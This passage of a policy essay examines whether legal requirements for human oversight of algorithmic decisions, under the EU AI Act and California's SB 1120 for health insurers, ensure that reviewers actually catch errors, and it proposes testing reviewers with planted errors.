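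Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for products that other EU laws already regulate at least as strictly.

The AI literacy duty did change. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "support the development" of that knowledge, and the European Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The change matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, who will still need the competence that Article 26 requires. AI literacy is also different from skill in the work being checked. A radiologist could understand how image software goes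 wrong and still be out of practice at finding fractures.

### California's rule for health insurers

California puts more weight on professional knowledge. Health insurers there review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and many use software to help. Under SB 1120, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may decide whether a treatment is necessary, as DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains. The professional must be "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues", a phrase that was already in the state's insurance law, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The law also has disclosure and audit requirements, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

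If the software has already sorted the file and drafted a refusal, the doctor who formally makes the decision is in practice a reviewer. A doctor who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and could miss most of the software's errors despite being fully qualified.

| | Ability to detect the system's errors | Unaided skill | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The system's design must enable it; no test of the person | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
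| Article 26 | "Competence" and "training"; no test | Not mentioned separately | "Necessary support"; no minimum |
| SB 1120 | A licence and clinical competence; no test against the software's errors | No regular test without the software | No minimum for each case |

None of these rules requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, can still do the work unaided or have enough time. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but nobody has to state how accurate the reviewer is.

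More specific requirements could still come. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and a court might decide that a deployer cannot claim this without evidence. The European Commission also plans guidance on the duties of providers and deployers. But its guidelines are not binding, as its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

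### When review makes a bad system acceptable

A weak requirement for human review may do harm if it persuades people that a flawed system is safe. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He found that they relied on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people generally cannot do, such as judge when an algorithm is wrong. Governments with such policies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and answer critics by pointing to the person who has the final say.

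In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although the program's maker kept the calculation secret. The court ruled that the score must not determine the sentence, and it relied partly on judges to use their own discretion. That discretion is a safeguard only if judges can tell when a score is misleading, which is difficult if they don't know how the program produced it.

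Green's first claim, that people are poor at this kind of oversight, has good support, though reviewers do catch some errors. His second claim, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to test because researchers would need to know what governments would have done without the rules. Some might have rejected the algorithm, but others might have used it with no reviewer.

Oversight rules can also create a loophole. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. The AI Act seems harder to avoid this way. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines even if a human is involved.

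Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. They would have to show that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. In 2022, Green wrote that no policy required such evidence.

### Who gets the blame

Reviewers can also take blame that belongs elsewhere. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), whose work Green cites, called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they may have had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

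The AI Act gives some protection against this, since its duties and fines fall on providers, deployers and other businesses rather than on the employee who reviews the output. An employer could still discipline that employee. California's law leaves the doctor more exposed, because it requires the doctor to make the decision.

Blaming a reviewer is sometimes fair. A doctor who had the full file, plenty of time and the freedom to decide, but signed without reading, has failed at the job. A test with planted errors could help to distinguish negligence from a badly designed job. If competent colleagues with the same workload miss 40 per cent of errors of a certain kind, a single miss is poor evidence of negligence, and the fault is more likely to lie with whoever designed the job.

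### Accountability, appeal and the power to stop

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A person can also take responsibility for a decision, hear an appeal or stop a system that is doing harm. Some of these purposes require more skill from the reviewer than others.

A reviewer needs little skill if their role is only to put their name to each decision, but the law can hold the organisation responsible without them. To add more than a signature, a reviewer needs to understand the case well enough to explain why the decision was right for this applicant, rather than just repeat the software's explanation.

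Appeals make the reviewer's task easier, because the applicant says what went wrong and may supply facts that the system lacked. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If 40 per cent of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 2 per cent of the others do, there are 390 appeals, of which 200 are justified. A reviewer who judges 80 per cent of appeals correctly fixes 160 wrong decisions and overturns 38 correct ones. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 cases and overruled the system whenever they disagreed, they would overturn far more correct decisions than they fixed wrong ones, as in the fracture example.

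So even a fairly weak reviewer can be useful on appeal. However, 300 people with wrong decisions never appealed, and appeals cannot replace checking when people do not know that something went wrong, such as a patient whose adenoma went unnoticed. The reviewer also has to be willing to overrule the system, or the mistake will stand.

Stopping a system can take little expertise when the fault is obvious. If an insurer's software refuses 10 per cent of claims one week and 30 per cent the next, a manager with no medical training can see that something may be wrong and suspend the software. A steady bias against patients with a rare disease is harder to notice, and someone who knows the disease may have to read individual files to find it.

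Once the system stops, people again need the skill to work without it. Bainbridge's argument is weakest where people can shut a process down with little disruption. A company can usually pause recruitment for a week, but an insurer cannot leave urgent requests unanswered. If the insurer no longer has enough doctors who can assess those requests without the software, its managers will hesitate to use the stop button, and patients will have to wait if they use it.

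### What a testable standard could measure

A legal standard could start by defining a meaningful check as review that removes a material share of the system's errors and adds fewer than it removes. Testers would give reviewers a mix of outputs already known to be right or wrong, then count the errors they correct and the correct outputs they make wrong. Reviewers would need their usual workload and tools during the test. Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) quotes Green's observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", and a test without time pressure would hide that problem.

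How many correct outputs a reviewer can acceptably spoil depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of them, or 30. Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3 per cent. If the system makes only ten errors, the same reviewer corrects six and must spoil fewer than six of the 990 correct outputs, or 0.6 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a reviewer meets that limit, testers would need to see the reviewer check about 500 correct outputs without spoiling any. For very accurate systems, testers would therefore have to pool results from several reviewers. A regulator could also give more weight to the errors that do most harm.

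Override rates and minimum times per case are better used as warnings that a test is needed than as substitutes for one. Override rates are convenient because Article 26 already requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. However, a reviewer who changes 1 per cent of outputs may be checking an excellent system carefully or approving a poor one without looking. A minimum time per case is also unreliable, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

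Where reviewers may have to take over, the standard would also need to require regular tests of how well they work without the software, like the operating test that reactor operators must pass every year. Reviewers who judge scans or insurance claims could be tested on recorded cases. To test the power to stop the software, an organisation could switch it off for a planned day and see whether its staff can handle the urgent work.

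A regulator or an independent examiner would need to choose the test cases, since an employer could choose easy ones, and add new kinds of error as the system changed. If reviewers failed the test, the employer could give them more time, better information or fewer cases. If they still failed, the employer could no longer count their review as a safeguard and would have to justify the system by its accuracy without them.
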